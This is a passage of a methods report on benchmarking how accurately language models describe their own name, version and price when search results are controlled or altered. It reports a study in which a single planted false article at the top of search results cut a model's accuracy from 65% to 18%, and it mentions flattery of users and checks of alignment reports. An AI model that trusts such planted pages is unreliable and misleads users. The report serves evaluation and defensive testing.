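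A model's behavior, such as whether it flatters users, is harder to check from inside a conversation because the model can't observe its other conversations. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports "no new concerning alignment properties", meaning that its tests found no new signs of harmful aims or conduct. If a user asks about this, the model should attribute the finding to Anthropic and use the identifier in its record to look for independent tests of the same release.

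## Testing whether a fix works

An operator who adds a trusted record or restricts a model's searches needs to know whether the model's self-reports improve. No published benchmark appears to vary what a model retrieves and then score what it reports about itself. Yan and colleagues and Krishna and Jain asked models about themselves without search, while Yang and colleagues edited search results but asked about outside facts. Variengien came closest with a quick experiment, asking models about themselves with and without web access, but did not control what their searches returned. A better test could combine these methods and score the answers with the rules used in entity linking.

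### What to measure

A self-report can be right about a model's family and silent or wrong about its version, so each level of the name needs its own score:

accuracy at a level = answers that are right at that level / all answers

In Yan and colleagues' test, 64.4% of the answers named nothing false, but only the 8.0% that gave the exact model were precise enough to look up a price. A further 10.4% named the right vendor but the wrong model.

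Accuracy alone treats silence and error alike. A second measure separates them:

false self-attribution rate = answers that state something false about the running model / all answers

If Claude Opus 5.5 answers "I am Claude", its version accuracy falls, but it has said nothing false about itself. The answer "I am Claude Opus 5" lowers its version accuracy and also counts as a false statement about itself. A tester can also count namesake, version, stand-in and false-claim errors separately by tracing each false statement to the page it came from.

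No-match decisions need two measures, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other:

precision = correct no-match decisions / all no-match decisions

recall = correct no-match decisions / all cases in which nothing matched

In *It's All About the Confidence*, about two-thirds of the language model's no-match decisions on Swedish texts were right (precision 0.679), but it missed more than four in five of the names that had no match (recall 0.184). A chatbot with the same recall would accept most pages about other things as pages about itself.

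Tests that leave out no-match cases make linkers look better than they are. In *Learn to Not Link*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested BLINK on AIDA, a standard collection. BLINK was right 87.5% of the time without the no-match cases and 79.6% with them, and it recognized only 45.2% of the names that had no match. They also checked 300 of AIDA's no-match labels by hand and found that about 10% were wrong.

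A final answer often doesn't show which entity the model answered about. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a test in which models identify something from clues and then calculate a figure about it, asks for the entity and the answer on separate lines. In a self-report test, if Opus 5.5 is asked for its own price and writes "Claude Opus 5" on the first line, it has made a version error, whatever price it gives on the second. *DRBENCHER* accepts a name that contains the expected name or is contained in it, so its matching rule would miss this error because "Claude Opus 5.5" contains "Claude Opus 5". Asking for the entity could also prompt a model to check its identity, so some runs should leave that line out.

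The last measure is the effect of retrieval:

effect of retrieval = accuracy with search − accuracy without search

Search can change many answers without changing overall accuracy. If it corrects 20 answers in 100 and makes 20 others wrong, accuracy stays the same, so a tester should report both numbers.

This difference measures the effect of offering search, but a model may not use it. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, models rarely searched under the default prompt. If a model searches in 10% of trials and offering search raises overall accuracy by 3 percentage points, then searching raised accuracy in those trials by 30 points, assuming the offer didn't affect the other trials. Comparing trials with and without searches would be misleading, because the model chooses when to search and may do so mainly for harder questions.

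### Three types of question

A test should give separate scores for questions about stable facts, questions about changing facts, and questions with no true answer, because search helps mainly with changing facts and can worsen answers to the other two kinds.

Questions with no true answer also need a definition of a correct response. *AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, accepts either a refusal or a response that points out the mistaken assumption and answers a corrected question. By that standard, "I have no surname, but my product name is Grok 4" would be correct.

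An example with invented numbers shows how an overall score can mislead.

| Question type | Accuracy with open search | Accuracy without search |
|---|---|---|
| Stable facts | 85% | 90% |
| Changing facts | 80% | 10% |
| No true answer | 60% | 95% |

If users ask 100 questions about stable facts, 60 about changing facts and 40 with no true answer, open search wins:

- Open search: 85 + 48 + 24 = 157 correct
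- No search: 90 + 6 + 38 = 134 correct

If they ask 100, 20 and 80 instead, it loses:

- Open search: 85 + 16 + 48 = 149 correct
- No search: 90 + 2 + 76 = 168 correct

The model and its search tool are the same in both cases. With 100 questions about stable facts and 100 of the other two types, open search gives more correct answers only if at least 39 of the second 100 concern changing facts. A system that searched only for changing facts would do better than both policies, with 176 correct answers in the first case and 182 in the second, but only if it always recognized the type of question.

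An operator can estimate the mix from its own users' questions. A public benchmark can't match every operator's mix, so it should report the three scores separately. Operators may also want to weight the errors, since one offensive surname could do a company more damage than several outdated prices.

### Crossing the remedies with the results

To compare the remedies, a tester can vary three things:

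- Search: none, open, or restricted to official sites.
- Identity record: absent or present.
- Result set: clean, or with pages about a namesake, pages about a predecessor, or a joke about the right model.

This gives 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 combinations, but only 18 are distinct, because the result set makes no difference without search. The clean set contains accurate pages about the running model, and each of the other sets replaces some of them with misleading ones. To imitate release day, the tester can also remove every page about the new model. Zhu and colleagues similarly created no-match cases by deleting the right candidate from a tenth of the examples that had one.

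In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested the effect of a single controlled change. They used GPT-5 to generate four small invented webs with 15,476 articles in total. In one condition, they placed one false article at the top of the first search results. They asked 587 questions ten times each in every condition. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though it could keep searching and reading accurate articles. The models are old, but because everything else stayed the same, the added article clearly caused the drop.

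Shah and Ozgur invented the subjects, so the models could not answer from memory. The model under test is real, so a tester can instead change its price on a saved copy of the official page. A model that reports the altered price almost certainly read it on that page.

Testing a remedy on only one set of search results could hide its value. Restricting search should help mainly when the results include jokes, while a record that states the model's version should help mainly when they include pages about a predecessor. Suppose such a record raises accuracy from 90% to 92% with clean results and from 40% to 80% with pages about a predecessor. A test with only clean results would show the 2-point gain and miss the 40-point one.

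Changing the search results won't reveal every stand-in error, because the model can make the mistake when it writes the query. The test therefore also needs questions about the model's opinions and a log of its searches.

### Replaying fixed search results

With live search, two models can receive different pages for the same query. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that when researchers repeated 100 Google queries almost immediately, the two lists of ten results had 7.67 in common on average. After a week, they had 6.01 in common. AI-written summaries can vary more. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), the links from two runs overlapped by 45% for ordinary Google search and 18% for its AI Overviews.

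Scores can stay about the same even when the search results change. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), researchers repeated their searches for general-knowledge questions after about three months. The old and new top three results overlapped by less than half, but an AI judge was about as reliable with the new results. Results about a new model may be less stable in quality, because people write most of the early reviews and corrections in its first three months.

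The right answers can also change. *EverydayBench* (2026) checks agents' claims against the live pages they cite. The average score for the same outputs fell from 68.98% to 61.42% in 30 days because the pages had changed. A tester should save the official price list when the model answers and score the answer against that copy.

Researchers have several ways to keep search results fixed. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, saves each search response and reuses it when the same query and settings recur. *RAVine* (2025) replaces the live web with a searchable collection of about 11 million saved pages. *OWE-Bench* uses snapshots that exclude content newer than a chosen date.

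| Method | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put the same pages in every prompt, as Lee and colleagues did | Isolates how the model reads them | Hides mistakes in the query |
| Save and reuse responses, as in *SciHazard* | The same query gets the same results | A new query goes to the live web |
| Search a fixed collection, as in *RAVine* | Any query gets repeatable results | The ranking may differ from a real search engine's |
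| Search a dated snapshot, as in *OWE-Bench* | Approximates the web on a given day | Some later content may get in |

A fixed collection of pages is best for the main test because the model's query still determines which pages it gets. If a Kimi model misidentifies itself as Claude and searches for Claude's price, it should get pages about Claude. Supplying pages about Kimi regardless of the query would hide the mistake. The tester would have to add current pages about each model and its namesakes to the collection.

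A dated snapshot would help compare a model's self-reports on release day with those from a month later. In an audit of *OWE-Bench*, 4 of 600 search sessions returned content that was too recent or that the researchers could not date. For cases where live search is unavoidable, *When Search Agents Should Ask* recommends testing all the agents within a short period and publishing the raw search responses.

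### Judges and hidden prompts

An AI judge may be older than the model it is scoring and have no information about it. Such a judge may mark "I am Claude Opus 5.5" as false even when the tester supplies that name as the right answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that AI judges often fail to follow a supplied answer that conflicts with their own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o, based on 50 examples, and suggests that stronger models may have it too.

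An ordinary program can compare names, identifiers and prices exactly, but a judge is still useful for deciding whether a sentence is a self-report, a guess or part of a story. The tester could first replace model names with neutral labels so that the judge's prior associations with those names affect its decisions less.

A judge needs stricter instructions to catch namesake errors. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognize people and projects, tells its judge to reject facts about someone else with the same name. The judge may use its own knowledge to reject a claim, but must verify it before accepting it. For a new AI model, the tester would have to give the judge the facts, or it might reject true claims.

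People should check a sample of the judge's decisions. For *BlindToChange* (2026), a test of whether agents notice changes, one of the researchers labeled 400 answers that the judge had accepted and 400 that it had rejected, without seeing the judge's decisions. The researcher and the judge agreed on 794 of the 800. Sampling both groups equally matters because a random sample might contain very few examples of the rarer decision.

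A hidden prompt can also spoil the comparison. If a host adds the model's name to every request, the no-record condition will contain a record, and the tester's own record will appear to do little. Consumer websites are unsuitable for that condition for the same reason. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, GPT-4o identified itself every time through its web interface, which appeared to include identity text. Testers can detect such additions by counting the tokens in a very short request, as in the 190-model sweep. They can then use the method in *Forty Questions* to check that the host is running the advertised model.

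### How many answers are enough

Scores vary even when nothing has changed. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) reports that seven runs of one unchanged financial research agent met between 105 and 123 of 149 criteria. An automated improvement process later accepted a change that gained seven criteria, although two consecutive runs of the unchanged agent had also differed by seven. *DR Tulu* reports that GPT-4.1 gave different final answers to 29.3% of 300 questions when it researched them twice. Judging the same answers twice changed the score by only 1.3 points, so repeating the model's runs matters more than repeating the judge's.

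Rare errors need large samples. If a model makes no false self-attributions in 100 independent answers, its true error rate could still be several percent. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses the exact method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For zero errors in 100 answers, the upper end of the 95% interval is the error rate p at which a run of 100 correct answers would have a 2.5% chance:

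(1 − p)^100 = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036

The interval therefore runs from 0% to 3.6%. At 3.6%, a chatbot that answered a million questions about itself would make 36,000 false self-attributions. With no errors in 1,000 answers, the upper end falls to about 0.37%.

Comparing two remedies takes even more answers. If their error rates are 2% and 1%, a tester needs about 2,300 independent answers for each remedy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the full design, asking 30 questions of each type five times in all 18 conditions produces 8,100 answers per model, but only 450 per condition, which is too few to tell 1% from 2%.

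Repeated answers to one question provide less information than the same number of answers to different questions. In Yan and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 all ten times, and the finance agent read an Amazon filing for the wrong period in six of its seven runs. A tester with a limited budget should therefore write more questions before adding repetitions. The tester should also use the same questions in every condition and treat the answers to each question as a group when calculating uncertainty.
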